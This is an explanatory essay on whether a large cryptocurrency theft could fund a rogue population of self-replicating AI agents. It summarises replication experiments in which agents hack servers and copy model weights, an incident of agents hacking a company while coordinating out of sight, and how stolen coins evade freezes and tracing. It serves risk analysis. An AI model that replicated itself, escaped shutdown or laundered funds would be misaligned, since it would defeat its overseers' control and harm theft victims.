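# Could a single large theft make a rogue AI population dangerously rich?

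## Rogue AI populations and why one theft could matter

A rogue AI population is a large number of copies of AI agents that run outside anyone's control and pay for their own computing. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, browse the web, write to people and move money. Every copy needs a machine that somebody owns or rents out, so the population would depend on its income much as a business does.

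Nobody has found a rogue AI population in the wild, but researchers have worked out what one would need, and money is near the top of the list. It might earn money slowly, from fraud, hijacked computers or freelance work. With cryptocurrency, a single theft could also bring in more in a day than years of petty crime. Human thieves have done this several times, most notably at the Ronin bridge in 2022 and at the exchanges Bybit in 2025 and Binance in October 2026.

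### From a loose model to a population

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, proposed a first version of the idea in July 2023. It used the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the capacity of agents to "acquire resources, create copies of themselves, and adapt to novel challenges" (quoted in Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*). In November 2024 Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes set out METR's fuller account, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In this model, an AI spreads beyond its developer's control and its copies acquire money and computing power. They use the surplus to run more copies, so the population grows, and at some size it can do harm that a few stray copies could not.

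To spread, a rogue AI population needs copies of the model's weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without asking the company that made it. Developers of "open-weight" models publish this file, so the weights don't need to escape.

The growth step depends mainly on the cost of renting hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of the hardware used in its experiments at $1–2 an hour for one A100, a datacenter chip, and $5–8 an hour for a pair of faster H100s. Running one A100 around the clock costs roughly $8,800–17,500 a year. A thousand copies, each on its own A100, would need $9–18 million a year to keep running without growing.

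METR gave rogue replication low priority as a capability threshold, meaning a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. The big laboratories have since done the same. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for its stricter tier of safeguards, then downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for that tier in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

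Meanwhile, models have become much better at replicating themselves. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that splits replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, installing them on new machines and staying on those machines. They concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat but were improving fast. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. Nobody had yet tested all the steps in a single run.

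In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could hack into other machines and copy models onto them. They gave each agent one prompt and a vulnerable web server to attack. The agent had to break in, find login details, copy over a model and its supporting software, and get the copy to respond. Excluding refusals, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Both copied the open-weight model Qwen because they had no access to Claude's own weights. A smaller Qwen model that fits on a single A100 copied itself in a third of its attempts. In a separate demonstration, that smaller model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

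The targets were easy because each had one simple vulnerability and none of the defenses a company would normally run, and the agent knew the address to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues think the likely bottleneck outside tests is finding servers that both have the right chips and are open to attack. Few internet-facing servers have such chips.

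Replication may not need those chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report Anthropic experiments on cheap household devices and judge that small models may be months away from copying themselves across such devices, with a doubling time of days. However, these devices run models slowly. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) notes that fifteen networked Android TV boxes, at about $55 each, ran a mid-sized model at 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second. That is under 34,000 tokens a day, very little for a working agent. He also quotes the researchers' caveat, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

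Events outside the laboratory have not gone as far. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers an incident in which OpenAI agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the work on an unsanctioned message board. The essay *On the loose* points out that the weights never left OpenAI's computers, so someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of containment as things that have happened, and full escape as still hypothetical.

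### Nuisance or catastrophe

One camp expects that even fully escaped agents would remain a nuisance, something like today's botnets and scam gangs. They would earn slowly, because fraud and odd jobs pay slowly and legitimate companies with far more computing would compete for the same work. Victims could report them, so police, banks and cloud providers would keep shutting copies down. The agents also couldn't easily improve themselves. *What if agent 4 breaks out*, a forum post that works through several escape scenarios, reasons that if progress takes long enough and needs enormous amounts of computing, rogue AIs "would not be able to improve very fast".

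AI agents' limited competence is also a reason for calm, but only a temporary one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) put the threshold for autonomous replication at tasks that take a person weeks, when GPT-5 could complete tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. Air and colleagues cite a METR finding that the length of task agents can handle doubles roughly every four months. If that trend continued from August 2025, agents would handle tasks of about 37 hours by December 2026, close to one working week.

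A recent case of an AI agent used for illicit earning fits the nuisance picture reasonably well. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, October 2026) reports on a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency, which means spending computing power to earn newly issued coins. An operation like this may well have a human owner who keeps the coins, but with or without one, mining earns money a little at a time.

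The other camp expects growth, mainly because of selection. Copies that hide better or "make money more efficiently", in the words of *The AI Risk Spectrum*, will outcompete the rest, so policing would leave a population that is harder to eliminate. Speed also favors growth, since each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* points out that agents could also earn money by freelancing or running a small software business, which would be harder to spot than crime. Rogue AIs would also get some computing for free by capturing machines. An experimental AI worm built by the research group CleverHans works out a separate attack for each target and adds every machine it captures to its own infrastructure. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade told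 The Guardian, in remarks reprinted by Futurism, that the world is fast nearing the point where no one could shut a rogue AI down.

The selection argument is weaker than it sounds. Selection needs copies that vary, and enough of them must survive for long enough, but many lineages die out. It is also uncertain whether AIs would be motivated to replicate. Air and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Still, the view that rogue AIs would remain a nuisance assumes that their enemies can cut a population back faster than it can earn, and one large event, such as a theft, could change that.

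### How a theft would skip the slow part

In an invented example, a population of 100 copies, each on one rented chip, earns 10% more than its rent every month and spends the whole surplus on new copies. It would take about four years to reach 10,000 copies. If there is also a 5% chance each month that somebody wipes the population out, it has about a 9% chance of lasting that long. Nearly all the protection in this example comes from slow income, which keeps the population small while it faces that risk month after month.

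If the same 100 copies had $100 million they could actually spend, they could immediately rent 10,000 chips for seven to fourteen months at Palisade's prices. They would skip the four years of fraud and odd jobs, along with the complaints those would have produced. The sum is also small compared with the record thefts, which range from hundreds of millions of dollars into the billions. Money would matter most for getting large numbers of fast chips and services that only people or companies sell, because hijacking supplies both poorly.

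Defenders of the nuisance view have decent replies. A record theft is very conspicuous, and investigators start tracing the money within hours. To turn the money into the 10,000 chips, the population would have to get past freezes, laundering costs and suppliers who ask questions, and it may be unable to use a fortune quickly even if it keeps one. These objections concern how much a thief can keep and spend, and how fast. The older argument, that illicit income arrives too slowly to matter, does not apply to a population that already has the money.

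### What cryptocurrency is and who can hold it

Cryptocurrency is money recorded as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Each entry belongs to an address, and each address comes from a pair of keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The public key determines the address where others can send funds, and the private key is used to sign transfers out. The network checks only the signature, so anyone who learns the private key can take the money, and usually no one can reverse the transfer.

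A wallet is the software or device that stores private keys. A hot wallet keeps them on a machine connected to the internet, which makes payments quick and theft easier. A cold wallet keeps them offline. Exchanges, the companies where people trade cryptocurrency for ordinary money or other coins, hold keys for millions of customers, and this concentration makes a billion-dollar theft possible. They usually keep most of the funds in cold wallets and a working balance in hot ones.

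Several other services matter to anyone who wants to move or spend stolen coins:

- A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another. It commonly locks the coins on one side and issues matching tokens on the other, so large sums build up inside it.
- A stablecoin is a token pegged to a currency, usually the dollar. It spares the holder the price swings of bitcoin, but a company issues it, and that company can often freeze it.
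- A decentralized exchange swaps one token for another through smart contracts, programs that run on the blockchain itself. No company takes custody of the coins, and users generally show no identification.
- A mixer pools many people's coins and pays them out again, so that an observer has trouble matching deposits to withdrawals.
- An over-the-counter broker is a dealer who trades large sums directly with a customer, away from the public order book of an exchange. Some ask careful questions about where the coins came from, and some do not.

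An AI agent can create as many blockchain addresses as it likes, because each needs only a key pair, which any computer can generate in a fraction of a second. The network cannot detect whether a human, a company or a program holds the private key. A bank account, by contrast, requires a legal person, and banks must identify their customers and can refuse payments or freeze accounts. Marino and Juels (2026) observe in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that METR's early tests for self-replication included setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

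Marino and Juels argue that an AI's ability to control cryptocurrency should itself count as a dangerous capability, because coins are easily exchanged for goods, services and computing. They attribute the danger to four properties of blockchains: no authority governs them, no one can alter what they record, addresses carry no names, and strangers can trade without trusting each other. In their best-known example, an agent called Terminal of Truths received a wallet containing a joke token named $GOAT and promoted the token online, and its holding rose above $1 million. People gave the agent its wallet and its audience, so the case is better evidence that an AI can hold and promote cryptocurrency than that it can act independently.

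Marino and Juels's claim that blockchain accounts "can never be frozen" is too strong. It is close to right for bitcoin in a private wallet, but the issuers of most large stablecoins can block an address, and exchanges can freeze the coins they hold. Marino and Juels correctly locate the remaining controls at the on-ramps and off-ramps, where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money or goods, and in custodial wallets, where a company keeps the keys. Those controls can be evaded because some exchanges check identities poorly or operate from countries that do not require them to check.

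A more skeptical account comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group to which Juels also belongs. Its June 2026 survey covers how AI and cryptocurrency affect each other, and the University of Bern (2026) lists market abuse and collusion between trading agents among the risks it identifies. But the survey rejects the idea that a wallet makes an agent independent. According to Coin Insider's *IC3 Says Crypto Cannot Solve AI Trust Alone*, its researchers hold that crypto tools supply neither intelligence nor independent control. Programs can hold money, but few have yet shown that they can run their own finances. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* covers IC3 research on more than 1,900 projects, in which most platforms selling "AI agents" that trade showed no clear sign of any agent trading by itself, although their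 tokens were together worth over $3 billion.

No investigator has attributed any record-setting theft to a rogue AI. The FBI blames North Korea for the thefts from Bybit and Binance. Claims about a rogue AI population with a stolen fortune therefore rest on analogy with human thieves, based on how much they took, how much they lost to freezes and fees, and how long they waited to spend the rest. The analogy is strongest on the blockchain, where a transfer looks the same whoever signs it, and much weaker where a thief has to deal with people.

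## Stating a threshold that a theft can be tested against

Nobody can test the claim that a theft would make a rogue AI population "rich enough to be dangerous", because the claim contains no figure. Five million dollars would pay for many scams, but even five billion would not put a population level with a large AI company, so almost any theft is large enough on one reading of the phrase and too small on another. A testable version has to name an amount, a purpose and a deadline. For example, it could state that the population needs $60 million within six months of the theft, to rent 10,000 H100 chips for three months. Any given theft can be checked against this threshold, though the result wouldn't settle whether those chips would be enough for serious harm.

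The $60 million assumes that one H100 rents for $2.74 an hour, the mid-October 2026 price in an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, which would raise the cost of the same order to $77 million. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that prices have been falling since then, so a threshold in dollars should also give the date of the prices it uses.

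Economists have tested a wealth threshold of this kind in rural Bangladesh. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed 6,000 very poor households there for 11 years. A random half received an asset worth about 9,045 taka ($490, adjusted for local prices), and nearly all of them chose a cow. The researchers estimated a threshold of 9,309 taka. The gift alone fell just short of it, so the outcome depended on whether a household already had a little more, such as a cart for getting to market. Four years later, households that the gift had left below the threshold tended to have slid back into poverty, while those above it had tended to escape, and the gap between the two groups was wider after 11 years.

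That threshold has an amount, a purpose (running a small livestock business) and a time horizon. It was lower for people with higher earning potential, and a rogue population that earns more from each chip would likewise need a smaller windfall. The comparison is limited because, as Balboni and colleagues acknowledge, studies elsewhere have found very mixed evidence for such traps, and because nobody in Bangladesh was trying to take the cows back.

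### Enough for one purchase, or enough for months

A stock threshold is the amount of money needed for one purchase, such as the $60 million order. A flow threshold is a rate of spending that the population has to keep up for months. If the harmful project needed the same 10,000 chips for a full year, the population would have to spend $20 million a month, or $240 million in all. A theft that left it with $80 million would meet the stock threshold but not the flow threshold, because the money would run out after four months.

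A large enough theft can cover a population's continuing expenses, but how large depends on the population's purpose. If the purpose is to keep pace with a leading AI company, even a record theft is small. Hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The full headline value of the Binance theft equals about 37% of that quarter's revenue and would have covered Anthropic's operating expenses for 33 days. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about 23 times the theft. A rogue population would probably pay more for computing too. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on computing bought under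 short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals, and a fugitive population would probably struggle to find a supplier willing to sign a multi-year deal.

Crossing a stock threshold has lasting effects only if what the money buys raises income or lowers costs. Otherwise the money runs out and the population is back where it began. *Emergent poverty traps and inequality at multiple levels impedes social mobility* (2024) reports a simulation in which some poor people received a one-off injection of capital. Where the underlying conditions kept everybody poor, all the recipients fell back into poverty in all 20 runs. Where conditions let some people get rich, about 32% of recipients escaped. *Poverty traps are rare, but trappedness isn't* (Mengesha, Brouw and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in European household data, where income transfers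 did not reduce the risk of returning to poverty unless people's health also improved. The Bangladeshi cows worked because they produced income. Renting ten thousand chips might work too, if the copies running on them could earn more than the rent.

Additional agents might help the population grow in a way that a smaller one could not. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population whose members work together to break into more computing. They make one joint attempt each round, and its probability of success rises slowly with the number of agents. Success adds agents in proportion to the population's current size, and the population loses a fixed fraction of its agents every round. The population shrinks below a critical size, because losses exceed additions, and grows above it, even though no agent has become more capable. In their illustration, 16 agents succeed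 10% of the time but need 20% to break even, a rate the population would reach only at about 463 agents.

Renting one H100 for each of 463 agents would cost about $930,000 a month at the October price. If the threshold were real, a theft far smaller than the record ones could push a population past it. But the critical size depends heavily on how much agents gain from collaborating, a parameter Crawley and Tanaka set at 0.035. Raising it to 0.05 lowers the critical size to about 170, and reducing it to 0.02 raises the critical size to about 5,800. They call the model a toy theory and leave open whether any existing population is near such a threshold.

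### Steady income and sudden thefts

A simple equation separates what a population earns steadily from what it steals in one go:

W(t) = W₀ + (r − c)t + K₁ + K₂ + … + Kₙ

Here W(t) is the population's wealth after t months, and W₀ is its starting wealth. r is its steady monthly income, and c is its monthly running cost, mostly for computing. Each K is the amount it keeps from one theft, and n is the number of thefts so far. The term (r − c)t is the drift, and the K terms are the jumps.

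Suppose a rogue AI population has $1 million, earns $1.5 million a month and spends $1.2 million a month. It saves $300,000 a month, so it would take more than 16 years to reach $60 million. A single theft from which it kept $59 million would bring it to that total immediately.

This example may understate how much a population can gain from slow income, because it assumes the population saves its surplus instead of investing it. If the population spent the surplus on more copies and grew by 10% a month, its spending would rise from $1.2 million to $20 million a month in about two and a half years. A theft therefore saves the most time for a population whose income does not compound.

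Actuaries have studied nearly the same equation under the name "dual risk model", which describes a company with constant expenses and occasional random gains, such as a firm that lives off its discoveries. *Ruin and dividend measures in the renewal dual risk model* (Alcoforado, Bergel and colleagues, 2021) sets out the model's main properties. Wealth can rise past a target only at the moment of a gain, because it falls between gains. The same holds for a rogue population whose costs exceed its steady income. The company is certain to be ruined eventually unless its average gain exceeds what it spends in the average wait between gains.

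A population that meets that condition can still run out of money. Suppose one loses $1 million a month, holds $6 million and pulls off a theft once every 24 months on average, at random times. It meets the condition if it keeps more than $24 million from the average theft, but it has a 78% chance of running out of money before the first one because its reserves last only six months. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, so that a few huge thefts account for most of the total, the average can be high even though many populations run out of money before they pull off a huge theft.

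The equation also keeps c constant, which is unrealistic after a windfall. *A State-Dependent Dual Risk Model* (2015) lets a company's expenses rise once it has made more profit. A newly rich AI population's expenses would rise even more, because it would use the money to rent chips. Its wealth would jump on the day of the theft and then fall much faster than before.

### From headline value to spendable money

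The K in the equation is much harder to find out than the figure in the news. Marino and Juels treat coins as practically equivalent to the things they can buy, which is roughly right for a small sum that nobody is looking for. For a record theft, several losses and delays come between the two, and a chain of factors can account for them:

spendable by time t = H × (1 − f) × m × (1 − d) × g(t)

| Symbol | Meaning | How well outsiders can observe it |
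|---|---|---|
| H | Headline value: the market value of the stolen assets at the moment of the theft | Well, usually within hours, since blockchains and prices are public |
| f | Share of H that issuers, exchanges or others freeze | Fairly well, from their announcements, but the share can keep rising |
| m | Price at which the thief sells, divided by the price at the theft; above 1 if prices have risen | Partly: prices are public, but dates of sale may not be |
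| d | Share of the sale value lost to fees and discounts | Poorly, because brokers and launderers deal in private |
| g(t) | Share of the unfrozen assets that the thief has laundered by time t | Partly, up to the point where the trail disappears |

The share of a theft that gets frozen depends heavily on what the thief took. *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds* (Martin, 2026) reported that Binance had frozen just under half of the stolen assets by the next day. *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that an estimated $2.4 billion was in bitcoin and ether and may have been beyond the reach of issuers. Unlike stablecoins, those two coins have no issuer.

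Estimating g(t) from blockchain data is difficult because tracing can stop before the money reaches a supplier. *Tracing the Shadows* (2026) divides cryptocurrency laundering into three stages, in which the stolen funds are placed in attacker-controlled addresses, layered through many transfers and swaps, and sent to exit services such as exchanges and mixers. Its tracing method follows the money as far as the exit services and does not attempt to follow it through mixers. An investigator may therefore know that a thief has sent 60% of the coins into mixers without knowing whether the thief has spent any of them. Estimates of g(t) from blockchain data are better evidence of how much money investigators have lost track of than of how much has reached a supplier.

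A hypothetical theft shows how the factors combine. A population steals $1 billion, loses 40% to freezes, sells the rest at 90% of the original price and gives up 20% of the proceeds in fees and discounts, which leaves $432 million. If it launders the money evenly over three years, it gets $12 million a month. It reaches the stock threshold of $60 million after five months, a month before the deadline, and has $72 million after six. If the year of spending has to start then, at $20 million a month, the population fails the flow threshold because it runs out of money after nine months, even though it stole more than four times what the year would cost.

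The factors also affect one another. A thief can raise g(t) by accepting worse terms, but this raises d. Waiting may bring better terms, but it gives exchanges and police more time to freeze assets and exposes the thief to price changes. Multiplying the lowest f from one theft by the fastest g(t) from another would combine outcomes that no single theft has achieved. Where possible, estimates for a rogue population should take all the factors from the same theft.

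### Using the money in time

A theft that reaches the threshold counts only if the population can use the money before somebody disrupts it. This is the test of persistence. Disruption can happen even if some copies survive. Police might seize the keys to the wallets, or every copy that could sign a transfer might be gone, leaving the coins untouched.

Some researchers think a population could pass this test easily. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, coins the term "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents" for agents that nobody can shut down and that may also hold cryptocurrency wallets. It adds that agents with very different goals may all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, which is known as instrumental convergence. That would give agents a motive to persist, but it isn't evidence that they could do so against determined opponents. The survey defines these agents as unstoppable,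 but nobody has yet shown that any agent fits the definition.

Without that assumption, the outcome depends on how the time needed compares with the time available. In the invented theft, the population reaches $60 million after five months and needs three more months to use the chips. If it faces a 5% chance of destruction each month, as in the earlier example of 100 copies, it has a 66% chance of lasting the eight months. But a record theft would bring investigators. Crawley and Tanaka hold the loss rate constant but note that larger populations might lose more of their members through detection, and a famous theft could increase such losses in a population of any size. If the monthly risk rose to 20%, the chance of lasting eight months would drop to 17%.

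The population that saved $300,000 a month would have about a 1 in 24,000 chance of surviving long enough to reach $60 million, even at the lower risk. The one that reinvested and grew by 10% a month would have about a 19% chance of reaching $20 million a month in spending and sustaining it for three months, slightly better than the thief's chance at the higher risk.

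## How large the largest thefts are and how often they happen

The examples so far used hypothetical thefts. Real cryptocurrency thefts vary widely in size. The typical one would barely help a rogue AI population, but the headline value of the largest would pay for the $60 million chip order a hundred times. The table ranks seven of the largest thefts since 2022.

| Theft | Date | Headline value ($ million) | Multiple of $60 million |
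|---|---|---|---|
| Binance (exchange) | October 2026 | 6,360 | 106 |
| Bybit (exchange) | February 2025 | 1,460 | 24 |
| Ronin (bridge) | March 2022 | 620 | 10 |
| Bitget (exchange) | September 2026 | 388 | 6.5 |
| DMM Bitcoin (exchange) | 2024 | about 300 | 5 |
| KelpDAO (bridge) | April 2026 | 292 | 4.9 |
| Drift (trading protocol) | April 2026 | 285 | 4.8 |

The Binance value comes from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto* by TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency. Binance's own figure was around $6.3 billion (Matthews, 2026, *World's biggest crypto exchange hit by record $6.3 billion hack*). Chainalysis, a rival tracing company, gives about $6.4 billion in *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026). The values for Bybit, KelpDAO and Drift come from TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026*, and those for Ronin and Bitget come from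 White (2026), *It's always North Korea*. The DMM Bitcoin value is the least certain because it was calculated by subtraction. TRM Labs puts the five largest North Korean thefts at $9.1 billion in total, and the other four account for about $8.8 billion.

The ranking is incomplete because it omits Mt. Gox in 2014, Coincheck in 2018, Poly Network in 2021 and FTX in 2022, which each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. A theft's rank can also depend on what counts as stolen. In 2022 an attacker created 2 million BNB, a token linked to Binance, with a face value of about $570 million, but Matthews reports that the attacker got away with only about $115 million. This theft would rank fourth in the table at $570 million but would not make the table at $115 million.

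### Totals by year

The largest theft's share of the yearly total has grown from about a sixth in 2022 to nearly three quarters in 2026.

| Year and source of the count | Total stolen | Largest theft | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, Chainalysis | $3.8 billion | Ronin, $0.62 billion | 16% |
| 2025, Chainalysis | $3.4 billion | Bybit, $1.5 billion | 44% |
| 2025, TRM Labs | $2.7 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | 54% |
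| 2026 to 30 October, TRM Labs | about $8.7 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | 73% |

The 2022 total comes from *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* (2023), a summary by the investigative journalism network OCCRP that also gives $3.3 billion for 2021. For 2025, The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* reports Chainalysis's count up to early December, and Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025’s $2.7bn Crypto Theft* reports TRM Labs' count. The two companies evidently count different things, and Chainalysis's inclusion of 158,000 thefts from personal wallets may explain part of the gap. The 2026 total follows from TRM Labs' figures that North Korea took $7.4 billion and that this was 85% of everything stolen.

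Without each year's largest theft, the totals are much closer together. Thieves took about $3.2 billion in 2022 excluding the Ronin theft, $1.9 billion in 2025 excluding Bybit (on Chainalysis's count), and $2.3 billion in the first ten months of 2026 excluding Binance.

The number of thefts is a poor guide to the money lost. Hacks rose from 83 in the first half of 2025 to 207 in the first half of 2026, but the amount stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million, according to TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*. The 2025 total included the Bybit theft, whereas no theft of similar size occurred in the first half of 2026.

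Thefts as large as those in the table are much rarer. The table lists seven in 55 months, or about one every eight months, and this is a minimum because the table has gaps. Two of the seven exceeded $1 billion, 20 months apart, and four happened between April and October 2026. Losses tend to cluster. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) compiled 1,075 losses since 2020 in decentralized finance (DeFi), meaning lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. The monthly counts varied about three times as much as they would if losses arrived independently at a steady rate, so a quiet year is weak evidence about the next one.

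### North Korea's share

TRM Labs blames North Korea for all seven thefts in the table. It puts the country's share of all stolen value at under 10% in 2020 and 2021, 22% in 2022, 37% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025. The share for 2026 was 76% through April, after the KelpDAO and Drift thefts, and fell to 66% by the end of June as other thieves stole more. The Bitget and Binance thefts then raised it to 85%.

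The tracing companies do not always agree on North Korea's share. According to OCCRP's summary of Chainalysis's figures, North Korea stole most of the 2022 total, but TRM puts its share at 22%. From the start of 2021 to 29 October 2026, Chainalysis attributes $13.24 billion of $22.34 billion, or 59%, to suspected North Korean attacks, according to the Taiwanese news report *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (品傳媒, 2026). The report notes that nobody had said whether this count included the Binance theft of 29 October. It almost certainly does, because the other known thefts fall well short of $13.24 billion. White cites an earlier Chainalysis estimate that North Korea had stolen at least $6.75 billion by the end of 2025, and its other known thefts in 2026 add only about $1 billion.

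Chainalysis's figures leave about $9.1 billion for every other thief in the world over nearly six years, or roughly $1.6 billion a year.

### Measuring how unequal thefts are

Theft sizes have a heavy tail, which means the largest theft can exceed all the others combined. Human height has a light tail. The tallest of a thousand adults might be a fifth taller than average and would contribute about a thousandth of the group's combined height. The hacks that TRM Labs counted in the first half of 2026 had a median of $219,000 and a mean of $4.7 million. The Binance theft was 29,000 times as large as that median. If it had happened in those six months, it would have raised the mean to about $35 million and hardly changed the median.

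The gap between the largest theft and the median theft has been widening. In 2025, the largest was more than 1,000 times the median for the first time, according to a Chainalysis report carried by Asia Times. The Block reports that the top three thefts accounted for 69% of that year's losses from exchanges and other services.

The simplest model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

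The left side is the probability that a theft X is larger than x. The formula covers thefts above a minimum size m. The exponent α sets how quickly larger thefts become rare, and a lower α means a heavier tail. Thefts of at least $2 billion are half as common as thefts of at least $1 billion if α is 1, and a quarter as common if α is 2.

The Hill estimator calculates α from the largest events. It divides their number, k, by the sum of the natural logarithms of their sizes relative to the minimum:

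α ≈ k / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₖ/m)]

Six thefts in the table are larger than the minimum, Drift's $285 million. For Binance, the logarithm of the theft's size divided by that minimum is ln(6,360/285), or 3.11. For the other five, from largest to smallest, it is 1.63, 0.78, 0.31, 0.05 and 0.02. The six logarithms add up to 5.90, so α is 6/5.90, or about 1.02.

Six events are far too few for a precise estimate of α. *Scaling properties of extreme price fluctuations in Bitcoin markets* (2018) gives the standard error as α divided by the square root of the number of events. For these six events it is 0.42, so values from 0.2 to 1.8 are reasonably compatible with the data, and even this range relies on an approximation meant for large samples. The estimate is also probably too low because thefts are missing from the table. Adding Mt. Gox, Coincheck, Poly Network and FTX at a placeholder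 value of $500 million each raises it to 1.23. Removing the October 2026 Binance theft from the original table raises it to 1.79, a larger change than adding all four missing thefts.

*Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that a distribution with an exponent between 1 and 2 has a finite mean but infinite variance, the usual measure of spread. An average of past thefts therefore stabilizes very slowly, and one new event can change it substantially. The mean is αm/(α − 1), where α is the exponent and m is the minimum theft size, and it becomes extremely sensitive to α as α approaches 1. The average theft above $285 million would be about $650 million at an exponent of 1.79, $1.5 billion at 1.23 and over $14 billion at 1.02. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. Any estimate of an "expected" record theft therefore depends mostly on the choice of exponent.

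Published estimates from larger samples cover much the same range. Bundi fitted a close relative of the Pareto distribution to each part of DeFi. Converted to the exponent used here, the results are 1.3 to 1.6 for lending, stablecoins, decentralized exchanges and investment products, and about 0.5 for bridges (plausible range 0.3 to 1.7). Even in these samples, dropping only the largest lending loss raises the lending exponent from 1.3 to 2.9. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) gives an exponent of about 1.33 for 601 exploits, but it treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation of the fit, and in that kind of test a small p-value normally counts against the fit. The paper's simpler and more useful finding is that fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits caused about 80% of the losses.

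Losses from other disasters have similar tails. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) collects exponents of 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquakes and around 0.7 for some windstorms. For cyberattacks that hit many companies at once, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) finds a Pareto-type tail plausible but says a proper test would need many more cases than the literature contains.

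This evidence doesn't establish that thefts follow a Pareto distribution. Bundi found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, fits the largest DeFi losses equally well. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal distribution and a Pareto distribution with a maximum fit the sizes of data breaches about equally well. The choice matters most for thefts larger than any yet seen, because a lognormal tail eventually thins out faster. The next step requires only a heavy tail, which both distributions have.

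### One big jump

If the heights of two people add up to 4.2 meters, both are probably very tall. If two thefts add up to $6 billion, most likely one of them was enormous and the other ordinary. Mathematicians call this the principle of a single big jump. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) states it for n independent events drawn from the same heavy-tailed distribution. For a large enough x:

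P(X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(the largest of them > x)

The right side is in turn close to n × P(X > x), so a thief who commits twice as many thefts is about twice as likely to reach a huge total, almost entirely because one huge theft is about twice as likely. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes the contrasting case, typical of light tails, in which the two variables contribute equally to a large sum.

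An example with two thefts shows why. If theft sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and an exponent of 1.23, the chance that at least one of the two exceeds $100 million is about 1 in 144. The chance that both exceed $50 million, which would also bring the total past $100 million, is about 1 in 15,000, because two rare events together are much less likely than one event that is somewhat rarer.

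As in the dual risk model, a rogue AI population whose costs exceed its steady income can pass a wealth target only through a theft. That one theft has to cover the distance to the target plus everything lost in the meantime, as *The principle of a single big jump*, a paper on heavy-tailed random walks, explains. For example, a population might start with nothing and lose $1 million a month, somehow surviving on credit or hijacked machines. To pass a $60 million target with a theft after one year, it would have to keep more than $72 million of what it stole.

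A population that reaches a high wealth threshold would likely do so through a long period of small gains or losses followed by one theft that supplies nearly all the money. Someone watching its finances would see little warning, because its wealth a month before the theft would be much the same as a year before.

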